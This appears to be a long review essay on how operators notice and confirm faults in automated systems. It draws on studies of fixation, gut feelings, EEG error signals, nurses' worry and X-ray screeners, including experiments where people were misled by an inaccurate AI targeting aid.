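Woods and colleagues count the Three Mile Island crew among the teams that seem to have shown *fixation*, in which people keep an assessment despite opportunities to revise it. Typically, the first assessment is reasonable given the evidence at the time, and the error is keeping it as the situation changes. They call behaviour fixation only if it persists and cues that could have prompted a revision were available, which separates it from simple ignorance. They acknowledge that this makes the label vulnerable to hindsight, because a cue that "should" have alerted the crew is much easier to pick out once the outcome is known.

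Fixated people behave in different ways. Some try one hypothesis after another but never the correct one, so they look erratic. Some repeat the same action or recheck the same data even though they can see that it isn't working. Others insist that everything is fine and discount each warning. *Garden-path* problems encourage fixation because the early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer, while the later cues pointing to the right one are weaker.

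Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which a belief about a machine kept experienced doctors from suspecting it. To lower the patient's blood pressure, a doctor started an automatic controller that regulated the drip of a powerful drug. A closed valve in the tubing blocked the flow, and the controller sounded an alarm. The doctor opened the valve and restarted the controller, but the staff had assembled it in a way that let the drug run freely once the valve was open. The controller measured flow by counting drops, and a continuous stream has none, so it sounded the same alarm. This appeared to mean that no drug was flowing. By then the blood pressure was falling, and the doctor turned the controller off, but the drug kept running. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood-pressure figures, fell from above 160 to below 60.

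The doctors looked for the cause of the fall in blood pressure but ruled out the controller because it was off. Turning it off had cut its power but left the drug free to flow. They looked at the fluid bags only when they went to hang a new one, containing a drug to raise the pressure, and by then the first bag was nearly empty. They had meanwhile treated the low pressure correctly, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. Every reading from the controller fit their frame, so checking it again would not have helped. They needed to question whether "off" meant that the drug had stopped flowing, or to look at the bag.

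Fixated people may also fail to produce the evidence that would correct them. *From the Archives* summarizes a 2009 model of problem solving based on data from 39 anaesthesia residents, who faced a simulated patient with a breathing problem. In the model, acting is part of problem solving, along with interpreting and cultivating diagnoses. If that is right, a doctor who keeps repeating one treatment learns little about the diagnoses that would call for another.

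#### Why newcomers sometimes see it

According to Woods and colleagues, it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation. A newcomer has not committed to the team's explanation or spent time defending it. They also see all the evidence at once, whereas the team saw the misleading cues first and interpreted later evidence in light of them.

Reports of perceptive newcomers probably exaggerate this advantage, because cases in which a newcomer accepts the team's mistaken view are less likely to be reported. Three Mile Island is an uncertain example, because an operator testified both that an incoming shift supervisor had suggested closing the backup valve and that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. A newcomer may also lack the history that makes a reading alarming. For example, one low temperature on the baby's chart would have been much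 less alarming than four falling ones.

Teams can deliberately try to create a fresh viewpoint. Woods and colleagues suggest adding someone with a different background, having some members form their views separately, or asking one person or group to criticize the others' assessment. They also recommend better displays of what the monitored process is doing, because poor feedback often contributes to fixation.

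### Recognizing a sign before knowing what it means

If people can notice a subtle sign only by reinterpreting the situation, it is hard to see what prompts them to reinterpret it. The instructor suspected an infection because of the mottled skin, but she noticed the skin because she was alert to infection. Klein and colleagues call this the Höffding problem, after the Danish philosopher Harald Höffding, who wrote about recognition in 1889. They reply that the puzzle arises only if perception runs in one direction, from raw data to a conclusion. They think that in subtle cases the sign and the new interpretation can appear together.

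That reply is right, but it doesn't explain how the two can appear together. Part of the answer is that knowing what sepsis looks like is different from knowing that this baby has it. The instructor already knew what sepsis looks like when she walked past the incubator, and that was enough to make the baby's skin stand out. Similarly, people reading a smudged word use the word to identify a letter and the letters to identify the word, without settling either first.

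This answer covers only problems that a person already knows how to recognize. An operator facing a fault that nobody has seen before has no familiar pattern to compare it with, and can at best notice that the machine is not behaving as expected.

### The interviews behind the account

Klein and colleagues drew mainly on more than 1,000 incidents collected in earlier studies of people such as neonatal nurses, weather forecasters and fire commanders. The interviewers had used the *critical decision method*, in which a person outlines a difficult incident, then goes back over it with the interviewer to build a timeline. The interviewer asks about the key judgments, the information available for each, and which information the person remembers using, but not why they decided as they did. The interview ends with hypothetical questions.

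Klein and colleagues added new interviews with five wildland firefighters and three surgeons. The firefighters were commanders who had recently had to retreat to a safety zone, an area with nothing for a fire to burn. The surgeons watched videotapes of keyhole gallbladder operations, in which the surgeon may have to decide whether to switch to open surgery. These interviews covered fewer than ten incidents. The researchers did not code the accounts or count how often each kind of detection occurred.

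People who recall an incident know how it ended, and that can change their account of it. The instructor may sincerely remember suspecting an infection at first glance even if she only became worried while reading the chart. Some people can't say what alerted them even soon afterwards. Woods and Hollnagel describe a simulator study of nuclear plant operators in the year after Three Mile Island. The observers could not tell how one operator knew to check the reactor displays, and when they asked what prompted such checks, the operators made only vague general comments. A detailed interview account may therefore contain reasons that the person worked out later. The simulator study is also a reason to take unexplained suspicion seriously, since the observers saw the operator act on it.

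The choice of cases is a bigger problem for the claim against Cowan. Klein and colleagues mostly chose incidents with subtle cues because those are the hardest to detect. When a trained person notices what others miss, it is likely to look like sudden reinterpretation, while slow accumulations of obvious trouble would have interested them less. They report that none of their cases fitted accumulation, but in the same discussion they describe one strategy, in which several anomalies together prompted concern, as consistent with Cowan's model. When things go more slowly than expected, one firefighter told them, "I set an egg timer in my mind", and he withdraws if conditions keep getting worse. That sounds very much like a threshold, although it determines when he acts, not when he first becomes concerned.

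### Whether a threshold model fits the same incidents

A defender of threshold models can explain the two nurses without mentioning frames. Suppose mottled skin and poor colour are 20 times as common in septic babies as in others. An observer who knows this passes the suspicion threshold of 16 from the earlier example as soon as they see the signs. If an observer instead thinks the signs are equally common in both groups, the likelihood ratio is 1, and looking for longer doesn't make them more suspicious. Similarly, four falling temperature readings that each double the odds of infection multiply them by 16, but don't change the odds for someone who expects a cold baby's temperature to fall.

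The model can also allow expectations to change. The observer then assigns a probability to each of several explanations, predicts the next reading from each, and raises the probability of those that predict better. Reframing, as Klein and colleagues call it, would occur when a new explanation becomes more probable than the old one. This could happen suddenly, so reports of sudden changes of view do not count against the model.

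This defence works partly because the likelihood ratios can be chosen to fit the case. Anyone could explain why the trainee suspected sepsis and the instructor did not by assigning them different ratios. A person's frame could determine their ratios, in which case the two accounts are compatible, and for many incidents there may be no fact that would decide between them. The accounts do conflict over what happens when people explain evidence away.

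### The proposed test

Klein and colleagues predict that a framebreaker will have less effect on people who have already explained away a series of minor anomalies. Each explanation commits them further to their frame, until at some point they abandon it altogether. These people could therefore end up less suspicious than people who saw only the framebreaker, whereas they should end up more suspicious if evidence simply accumulates. Three minor anomalies that each double the odds of a fault, followed by decisive evidence that multiplies them by 20, raise the odds by a factor of 160, while the decisive evidence alone raises them by a factor of 20.

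No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly. *The Question of Questioning* (Lehman, 2024) reports seven studies of a related problem, which is how people come to question their frames. Some test strategies that encourage such questioning by having people consider how a situation could have been different.

The closest support comes from five studies by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, summarized by Byrne (2012) in *Latest results*. People who had explained an inconsistency between statements were later less likely to detect it. Control groups who judged which of the described events was more surprising showed no such effect, so thinking about the conflict was not enough to cause it. In an invented example, someone reads that an open valve always produces a flow, and then that this valve is open and there is no flow. After explaining that the pipe must be blocked, they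 start to read the rule as true only by default and no longer see a contradiction. That is often a sensible way to read a rule. The experiments also tested detection of the inconsistency that people had just explained, whereas Klein and colleagues predict resistance to new and stronger evidence.

Research on blurred pictures looks more like the proposed test, but its results conflict. In 1964, Bruner and Potter showed people pictures that slowly came into focus, and those who started with a more blurred version did worse at identifying them. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that Bruner and Potter suggested people hold on to a wrong answer until something obviously contradicts it, while other researchers attribute the delay to competition between possible answers. *The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli*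 reports that people who made many early guesses were more likely to recognize the pictures early. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong guesses get in the way, although people who guess freely may simply be better at the task. *Perception as hypothesis testing* goes further and concludes that there is no real evidence that early ambiguous views impair perception.

Explaining away odd readings may make operators harder to convince of a fault, but a direct test would need to rule out justified distrust of the gauge. An operator who has blamed three odd readings on a bad gauge has good reason to distrust a fourth, however extreme, and a threshold model with changing expectations would predict the same distrust. The decisive evidence should therefore come from a source the operator has had no reason to doubt, such as a second gauge that works on a different principle. If operators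 who had explained away the earlier readings still resisted that evidence more than operators who had never seen them, explaining away would itself be making them harder to convince.

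## How far a feeling that something is wrong can be trusted

An operator who reports having had "a bad feeling" about a machine may be claiming that their body or brain reacted before they could say what was wrong, that they felt this reaction, and that such feelings are usually right. Each claim needs separate evidence, because the brain can react to an error that the person never notices, and people can feel uneasy for reasons unrelated to the machine.

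### The gambling experiment

The best-known evidence that the body reacts first comes from a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) had people draw cards from four decks. Every card won play money, $100 in two decks and $50 in the other two, but some also carried a loss. On average, the $100 decks lost $25 a card and the $50 decks gained $25, which players had to discover for themselves. The experimenters recorded *skin conductance*, a common measure of arousal that rises when people sweat slightly. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked the players what they knew and felt about the game.

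Healthy players began to choose well before they could say which strategy worked best. They also began to sweat more before risky choices, apparently before they knew the choices were risky. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide people before conscious knowledge does. This conclusion supported the *somatic marker hypothesis* of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, which holds that bodily states tied to emotion help people decide. If the conclusion is right, an operator's unease could contain information the operator can't yet put into words.

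Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than the original open-ended questions revealed. They gave twenty students those questions and another twenty a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and the size and frequency of its losses, and named the deck they would keep if they could have only one. From the first questioning, after 20 cards, most could identify a good deck. Those who chose well could nearly always report facts that justified the choice.

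The two studies also defined a good choice differently. One of the $100 decks pays out nine times before its first loss, of $1,250, so a player who favours it early is responding sensibly to what they have seen. Maia and McClelland therefore judged each choice by the results the player had experienced so far.

They acknowledge that having knowledge doesn't prove that the players used it. They also didn't measure skin conductance, as Bechara, Damasio and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), Fernie and Tunney measured both knowledge and skin conductance in 32 participants. Most participants knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Until they did, their skin conductance before a choice did not distinguish good decks from bad. Only participants who showed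 knowledge of the decks during the game reacted more strongly after losses from the bad decks. Those losses are also larger on average, which could explain the stronger reaction without any hidden insight.

Fernie and Tunney add that the difference in skin conductance before choices in the 1997 study was never statistically significant. Other experiments had conflicting results. In one from 2003, the difference appeared within the first 40 cards, while in another from 2006, people made good choices long before it appeared.

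Even a real difference in sweating might not be a warning. Maia and McClelland describe a version of the game by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks had the more variable results. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, even though they clearly preferred those decks. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake. An operator's heart might similarly race during a difficult but normal start-up.

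The gambling experiment is therefore weak evidence that the body detects trouble before the person does. It also doesn't show that players felt the reaction, since the signals were originally interpreted as unconscious. A more modest version of Damasio's idea may still be true. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015) notes that critics appear to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. Emotion could instead help people reason about things they already partly know.

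### How the brain reacts to a person's own errors

There is much better evidence that the brain reacts quickly to a person's own mistakes. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews experiments in which people press buttons under time pressure. In one, people corrected a wrong press after 179 milliseconds on average, while an ordinary correct response came 382 milliseconds after the signal. Muscles become active at least 70 milliseconds before a button registers, so the correction began about 110 milliseconds after the error. That is too fast to be a response to anything on the screen, so people must be relying on an internal signal.

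Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, shows what may be part of the signal behind a feeling that something is wrong. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) reports that a negative wave called the *error-related negativity* (ERN) peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response, and a positive wave called the *error positivity* (Pe) follows at 350 to 500 milliseconds. A smaller ERN also appears after correct responses, so an ERN alone doesn't show that the person has made a mistake.

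Researchers long thought that the error-related negativity (ERN) appeared whether or not people noticed their error, and the error positivity (Pe) only if they did. *Error awareness and the insula* describes later studies in which people were less likely to notice an error when the ERN was smaller, but *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several others that found no such relationship. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that people can become aware of an error without an ERN, and that awareness goes with the Pe, so the ERN is not itself the feeling of having made a mistake.

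These findings apply only partly to someone watching a machine. One explanation of the ERN is that it arises when the brain compares the response a person made with the one they intended, but an operator watching an autopilot has made no response. The closer parallel is the *feedback-related negativity*, a similar wave that appears about 250 milliseconds after people see a result worse than they expected. It requires both a visible result and an expectation, and an operator may lack either.

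### How the brain reacts to a machine's errors

Somon's group tested supervision more directly in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*. Participants watched a simulated aircraft fly towards an obstacle, with five other obstacles nearby. The simulator announced whether it would turn left or right, and the picture froze. A second later, participants could click to say whether the turn was correct or would cause a new conflict. Each person judged 300 manoeuvres over two days, and the simulator was wrong in 120 of them. The researchers analysed the EEG of 18 people.

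The participants judged 97.6% of the manoeuvres correctly. The researchers call this a hit rate, but it covers both correct and wrong turns, so it doesn't show what share of the errors participants caught. Accuracy did not fall during the sessions, although participants became sleepier and more bored.

Brain activity differed when the machine was wrong. Between about 160 and 450 milliseconds after the announcement, errors produced stronger *theta* activity, a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second that researchers associate with the need for mental control. The voltage response between 530 and 610 milliseconds was weaker after errors, although the researchers had also expected errors to produce larger voltage waves. In their main test, they found no difference in the early negative wave, but in a second test, limited to the time and place where that wave usually appears, they found it slightly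 larger for errors.

This shows that the brain distinguishes a machine's errors from its correct actions within half a second, at least when a person is looking for errors and has all the information needed to spot them. It doesn't show that the brain does so before the person could have reported the error, because participants had to wait a second before answering. The researchers also left out every manoeuvre that a participant misjudged, so the study can't show whether the brain reacts to machine errors that the person misses, as an unconscious warning would require. Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that it does, because one of the later brain responses, the P300, was weaker when people watched a machine make an error than when they watched another person make one.

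### Brain signals when an AI gives wrong advice

Two recent preprints claim to have found brain signals that stay accurate when the person is wrong. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), seventeen people viewed a virtual landscape from a drone and decided whether each object was a target. An AI system marked objects red if it classed them as targets and blue if it did not. The researchers told participants that the AI could be wrong. When it was wrong and the light was poor, participants were right 43.5% of the time on average. Majority votes by simulated teams of eight did no better, at 42.6%, because the same false cue misled most of the members. The researchers then trained a program to classify each object from the participants' EEG. Teams that used the program's classifications instead of the participants' answers were right 68.3% of the time.

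The researchers believe that participants' visual systems had registered the object correctly even when they followed the AI. But the EEG signal concerned what the object was, and there is no evidence that participants felt a conflict with the AI's advice. A person who doesn't feel that conflict can't act on it without the EEG equipment. The teams were also combinations of the same seventeen people, put together by computer afterwards, so the millions of simulated team decisions do not make up for the small number of participants.

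When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence in their answers correlated only weakly with their accuracy (r = 0.158). Those who were very sure were right about 58% of the time, and those who were very unsure about 31%. Doubt was therefore some indication of a wrong answer, but even the most confident participants were often wrong.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast AI, which marked objects immediately and was right 78% of the time, with a slow one, which waited roughly a second or more and was right 90% of the time. When the advice was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. The researchers attribute the difference to the delay, which gave people time to form their own view. This is plausible and fits the general advice to look before consulting a machine, but the two systems also differed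 in reliability, which may have contributed.

The team results need more caution. With the slow AI, simulated teams of eight were right every time when their members' answers were weighted by response time. If eight people were each right 61% of the time and erred independently, a simple majority would be right only about 73% of the time. Weighting by response time may have favored the members who were right. But at 90% reliability, only about 15 of 150 objects would have had wrong cues, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. For teams misled by the fast AI, adding brain signals raised accuracy from 74% to 82%. Both preprints give the same number, sex and average age of participants, so they may well describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

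### Why successful hunches are poor evidence

None of these experiments measures how often an operator's unease about a machine is justified. Stories about hunches that turned out to be right can't do so either. To judge accuracy, one has to count four kinds of case:

| | There was a fault | There was no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator felt uneasy** | Successful hunch | False suspicion |
| **The operator felt fine** | Missed fault | Correct reassurance |

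Collections of hunches consist almost entirely of cases where an operator felt uneasy and there was a fault. People easily forget false suspicions, since a pump that seemed wrong one day and fine the next doesn't make much of a story. Suppose two operators can each recall 20 faults they sensed before any alarm. One felt uneasy 25 times in her career and the other 2,000 times. Their stories may be equally impressive, but the first was right 80% of the time and the second 1%.

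Such collections also leave out missed faults, and nobody can add the ones that remain undiscovered. If the first operator's plant had 1,000 faults while she was on duty, she sensed only 2% of them, however rarely her suspicions were wrong. The incident interviews behind Klein's account of suspicion have both gaps. The gaps matter little for learning how people notice problems, but they mean the interviews can't be used to measure accuracy.

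In a fair test, operators would record at regular times whether they feel uneasy, before anyone knows the outcome. Investigators would then look for faults just as hard after a calm report as after a worried one.

### Nurses' worry about patients

Hospitals have come closest to such a test, because many ask nurses to call for help when they are worried about a patient, even if they can't say why. In *Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients* (2016), Douw and colleagues had nurses on three Dutch surgical wards record their worry on every shift, along with nine signs that often underlie it, such as agitation or a change in breathing. Of 3,522 patients, 102 (2.9%) died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care.

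The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The area was 0.81 for worry alone and 0.86 for a standard early-warning score based on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

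For a single yes-or-no judgment, an area of 0.81 means that the hit rate is 62 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't determine either rate. For example, nurses who worried about 72% of the patients who deteriorated and 10% of the others would produce this figure. They would have worried about roughly 415 patients, of whom 73 deteriorated, so about 18% of their worries would have been right. With a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, about 11% would have been right. Because so few patients deteriorate, a worry can be wrong most of the time and still be a good reason to examine the patient.

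Adding worry to the early-warning score raised the area only from 0.86 to 0.87, while adding the nine signs raised it to 0.91. The vital signs evidently already showed much of what worried the nurses. The larger gain from the nine signs suggests that a nurse who can say what looks wrong gives colleagues more useful information than one who reports only a bad feeling. But part of that gain may come from the statistical model using the nine extra variables to fit these particular patients more closely.

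The nurses' worry had some influence on the outcome used to judge it. A worried nurse calls a doctor, who may move the patient to intensive care partly because the nurse is worried, and the transfer makes the worry look accurate. If the doctor treats the patient early enough to prevent a crisis, a justified worry counts as a false alarm. The published figures can't show which effect is larger.

Machine operators might not do as well as nurses. Nurses can touch their patients and ask how they feel, whereas operators often have only the readings that the designer chose to display. Patients' bodies also fail in broadly similar ways, while two control systems may fail quite differently, and a software update can change how either behaves. With a deterioration rate of nearly 3%, nurses get far more practice than most operators get with faults.

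### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who defended the skill of experts, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for observable cues to predict what happens next, and people must have the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein think nurses and firefighters often work under such conditions, but people who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, which fits the confidence ratings in the drone experiment.

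People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease. Similarly, an operator who distrusts a controller and keeps overriding it may cause the unstable behaviour that seems to justify the distrust.

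Nobody appears to have counted how many automation faults meet both conditions, but some come closer than others. A worn bearing tends to grow noisier and hotter in much the same way each time, and the mechanic who opens the machine can tell the operator what was wrong. A rare software error may have no regular warning signs, and engineers who find it will usually remove it, so the operator never meets it again. Operators get little practice with rare faults, even when the warning signs are regular. If an autopilot fault occurs once in 10,000 flying hours, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year will meet it about once every 14 years.

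One objection is that operators get plenty of practice with machines that are working. A pilot sees thousands of hours of normal flight, and each movement of the aircraft quickly confirms or contradicts what they expected. That could make an operator very good at noticing unusual behavior, even if they have never seen the machine fail.

An experienced operator's unease is worth taking seriously, but only as evidence that something is unusual. Machines often behave unusually without being faulty, for example in rare weather or in a mode the operator seldom uses. To learn which oddities matter, the operator has to find out what caused them. Someone who reports a strange vibration but never hears what the mechanics found may be no better at judging the next one.

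## What experience adds to suspecting and to confirming

One might expect years of work with a reliable machine to help an operator suspect faults more than it helps them confirm faults. Routine work teaches the operator what normal behaviour looks like, and to suspect a fault they only have to notice a departure from it. To confirm one, they have to know about particular faults and the tests that reveal them. Because faults are rare, routine work teaches little about them.

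This is a hypothesis. Few studies seem to measure both stages in novices and experts, and none of the experiments described so far did. Most of the evidence concerns only one premise at a time.

### Years, hours and failures

"Experience" can mean years in an occupation, hours with one machine, or exposure to that machine's failures. A pilot with 20 years at an airline may have moved to a new type of aircraft last month. A technician in a repair shop may have opened hundreds of broken gearboxes without ever supervising one in service. The hypothesis is about the second kind of experience, specifically hours with a machine while it is working properly.

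Years of experience may be a poor guide to skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flying practice predicted how well the pilots flew a precision approach by hand better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. Flying by hand and noticing a fault are different skills, so the study is only indirect evidence about suspicion.

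Operators can encounter failures in training. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, mention a four-year study of 5,717 airport security screeners by Halbherr and colleagues. The more hours screeners spent on computer-based training, the better they detected prohibited items, with large gains over roughly the first 50 hours and smaller ones after that. The training teaches screeners to recognize guns, knives and bombs, which they rarely see at a checkpoint.

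American rules require reactor operators both to stay familiar with the plant and to practise handling failures. According to Gan and Gan, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. They must also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. This yearly practice would be unnecessary if ordinary shifts taught operators enough about failures.

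### What routine work teaches

Experienced people know several things that novices don't, including what is typical. Klein and colleagues, who describe these differences, think the skill often lies in noticing how several signs vary together, and seldom in sharper eyesight. For example, a bearing temperature of 70°C may be normal for a pump under full load but odd for the same pump when it is idling, even though no alarm limit separates the two cases. Experienced people also paid attention to how fast a reading was changing and whether the change was speeding up.

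Experience also gives people expectations about what should happen next, but long practice with automation doesn't guarantee them. Klein and colleagues cite a simulator study in which Olson and Sarter had airline pilots accept or reject recommendations from automated flight-deck systems. Some recommendations conflicted with safe operation. The pilots had presumably watched such systems work for many hours, but they often missed the conflict because they couldn't anticipate how a recommendation would change the aircraft's later configuration.

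Experienced operators are more likely to know when a particular sensor gives misleading readings, and why. A novice may trust every reading at first and then, after one bad experience, distrust them all.

The nuclear plant operators whom Mumaw and colleagues studied show how specific this knowledge can be. They had to know how the sensors worked, which equipment was already out of order, and what repairs were under way. A plant in its normal state could have some equipment out of order, so a reading that would otherwise be alarming could be expected after a technician had taken a pump out of service.

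Some of what an operator knows about normal behaviour applies only to one plant in its present state. An operator who returns from a month's leave, or transfers from a similar plant, still has years of experience but doesn't know the plant's current defects. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes a later field study in which researchers watched eleven operators at a more automated plant for about 88 hours. Its findings suggest that computer-based control rooms require operators to know more about the interface itself. A new display could therefore make part of an operator's experience obsolete even if the plant stays the same.

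Neither field study, as described here, compares novices with experts, so the studies are better evidence of what operators need to know than of how much they learn from routine work.

### Noticing, checking and rare faults

The second premise, that suspicion needs only a departure from normal, is true of a machine that suddenly starts to shake. It is doubtful when a sign has an obvious innocent explanation. Knowing what can go wrong helps people decide where to look. According to Klein and colleagues, the nurse who suspected sepsis at a glance had seen enough babies deteriorate that she was looking for trouble. Her experience of sick babies probably mattered at least as much as her experience of healthy ones. Similarly, skilled weather forecasters arrive at work looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather they will need to watch, while less skilled forecasters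 often just try to make the best forecast they can.

The third premise probably overstates how much a person must know to confirm a fault. In a case from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control*, workers at a nuclear plant thought that some thermocouples, a type of temperature sensor, had failed. They searched blueprints and equipment manuals for the cause. The next morning, they measured 254°F on the outside of the vault that held the plant's charcoal beds, and realized that the thermocouples were working and the charcoal was on fire. The workers didn't have to be experts on charcoal fires to take that measurement; they only needed to think of a reading that didn't depend on the thermocouples.

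A written procedure or a colleague can often supply such a check, as the laboratory did for the nurse who doubted her test strips. Diagnosis depends more on knowing particular faults, because it requires telling one cause from another. The premise therefore fits diagnosis better than confirmation.

The fourth premise needs a distinction between faults in general and any particular fault. Suppose a plant can develop 100 different faults, each about once in 20 years. An operator who works 1,750 hours a year is on duty a fifth of the time. On average, they will be present for one fault a year, but for any particular fault only once a century. They therefore get regular practice at noticing that something is wrong but almost none at recognizing a fault they have seen before. This supports the hypothesis, although simulators can supply some of the missing practice.

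A narrower version of the hypothesis is more plausible than the original. Hours with a working machine should help operators most in suspecting faults that disturb a familiar pattern, less in suspecting faults that look like ordinary variation, and least in diagnosis. The airline pilots whom Nikolic and Sarter observed in a simulator partly fit this, since they seldom diagnosed the disturbances they noticed. But they noticed many of those disturbances late, and the study had no novices for comparison, so nobody can tell what the pilots' experience contributed.

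### Professionals and students at an X-ray screen

Chavaillaz and colleagues came closer to comparing two stages. They had certified airport screeners and students with no experience inspect 265 grey-scale X-ray images of cabin baggage. Half contained a gun or a knife. Participants had up to 20 seconds to decide whether each bag was safe. To reject a bag, they first had to click on the suspicious object, so the researchers could measure both whether participants reported a weapon and whether they had found it.

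Half of each group worked with an automated aid. They could switch it off, have it frame any suspicious bag, or have it frame the suspicious object itself. The aid was 75% reliable. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes gave a false alarm or framed the wrong object. The researchers told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail. After they excluded one student, each of the four groups had 15 people.

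| | d′ without aid | d′ with aid | Weapons located without aid | Weapons located with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 74% | 78% |
| Students | 1.15 | 1.49 | 42% | 57% |

The screeners separated dangerous bags from safe ones far better than the students. The average d′ and criterion imply that, without the aid, screeners rejected about 76% of the bags with weapons and students about 48%. Comparing these figures with the share of weapons located suggests that screeners clicked on the weapon in nearly all the bags they correctly rejected, and students in about seven out of eight. Most of the screeners' advantage therefore came from detecting that a bag contained a weapon rather than from locating it.

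That is weak support for the hypothesis. Someone who has spotted a gun normally knows where it is, and clicking on it provides no new evidence. In some of the bags where students clicked in the wrong place, they may well have missed the weapon and suspected something harmless. Airport staff confirm a suspicion by searching the bag by hand or testing it for traces of explosives, and the experiment included neither.

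The study also didn't test whether people can detect something just because it looks abnormal, because participants knew they were looking for guns and knives and had seen examples beforehand. The screeners had been in the job for only 16.5 months on average, and none for more than three years, but they had been selected and regularly trained to recognize such objects. Their skill may come more from that training than from inspecting ordinary bags.

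#### Why the screeners gained less from the aid

The aid raised the students' d′ by 0.34 and the screeners' by only 0.04. The difference between these gains was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.060), but the corresponding difference for locating weapons was significant (p = 0.009). Three of the fifteen screeners who had the aid never switched it on, which would lower their group's average gain even if the aid helps experts who use it.

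The aid made the screeners more willing to report a weapon but no better at telling weapons from harmless objects. Their criterion fell from 0.43 to 0.17, which implies that they caught about 84% of weapons instead of 76% and wrongly rejected about 9% of safe bags instead of 6%.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already decided, while the students used it to make the decision. The screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's warnings and 96% of its "no target" messages, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. These figures fit the suggestion, because a person who has already found the gun will agree with a warning about it. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that the screeners trusted the aid more. The researchers didn't ask participants how they had used it.

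A better test would compare newcomers, people with many hours on a machine that never failed, and people who had also practised with faults. On each trial, participants would first report any doubt, then choose a check, and then decide whether there was a fault. If the hypothesis is right, hours of routine operation would improve the first report more than the choice of check or the final decision. Some of the faults would have to be new to everyone, because the third group could otherwise do better by remembering them.

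### When experience gets in the way

The workers could blame their thermocouples because they knew that thermocouples can fail. Someone without that knowledge might have believed the readings and found the fire sooner. Klein and colleagues suggest that fixation may even be more common among experts, because they are better equipped to explain away inconvenient data. They cite work by Feltovich and colleagues on paediatric cardiologists who faced a case whose early signs pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The doctors used "knowledge shields", the researchers' term for arguments that a conflicting finding need not count against one's view.

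A list of known defects gives operators innocent explanations for abnormal readings. Suppose a healthy gauge reads high in 1% of checks when there is no fault and in 90% when there is one. If faults are present in 1 check of 1,000, a high reading raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 8%. If the operator knows the gauge is erratic and reads high in 30% of normal checks, the same reading raises the probability to only 0.3%. The operator is right to give that reading little weight, which prevents false suspicions, but real faults become easier to miss because a high reading is effectively no longer a reason to suspect one.

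Klein and colleagues describe a related problem. When a system has several faults at once, people may attribute every symptom to the first one they find and miss a second, more damaging one. An operator who already knows of ten old defects has ten possible explanations for a new fault's symptoms before it begins.

Habit can also mislead operators. An operator who has seen the same alarm prove false 50 times in a row has good reason to think it is usually false. But if 1 alarm in 50 were real, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing 50 false ones in a row. Operators can therefore learn that an alarm is usually false long before they have enough evidence that it is safe to ignore. Experts can also become complacent about automation that seldom fails.

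None of this shows that experts miss more faults than novices overall, because the cases cover only people whose explanations were wrong and leave out the many times such explanations were right. In the X-ray experiment, where misleading explanations played little part, experience was clearly an advantage.

### Whether automation erodes experience

The first premise assumes that the operator does the routine work or at least follows it closely, but automation may take that work away. Bainbridge raised this concern in 1983, and Gan and Gan cite later research that supports part of it. Arthur and colleagues found in 1998 that unused skills fade faster when they are mental or depend on accuracy than when they are physical. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the mental skills that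 manual flying requires.

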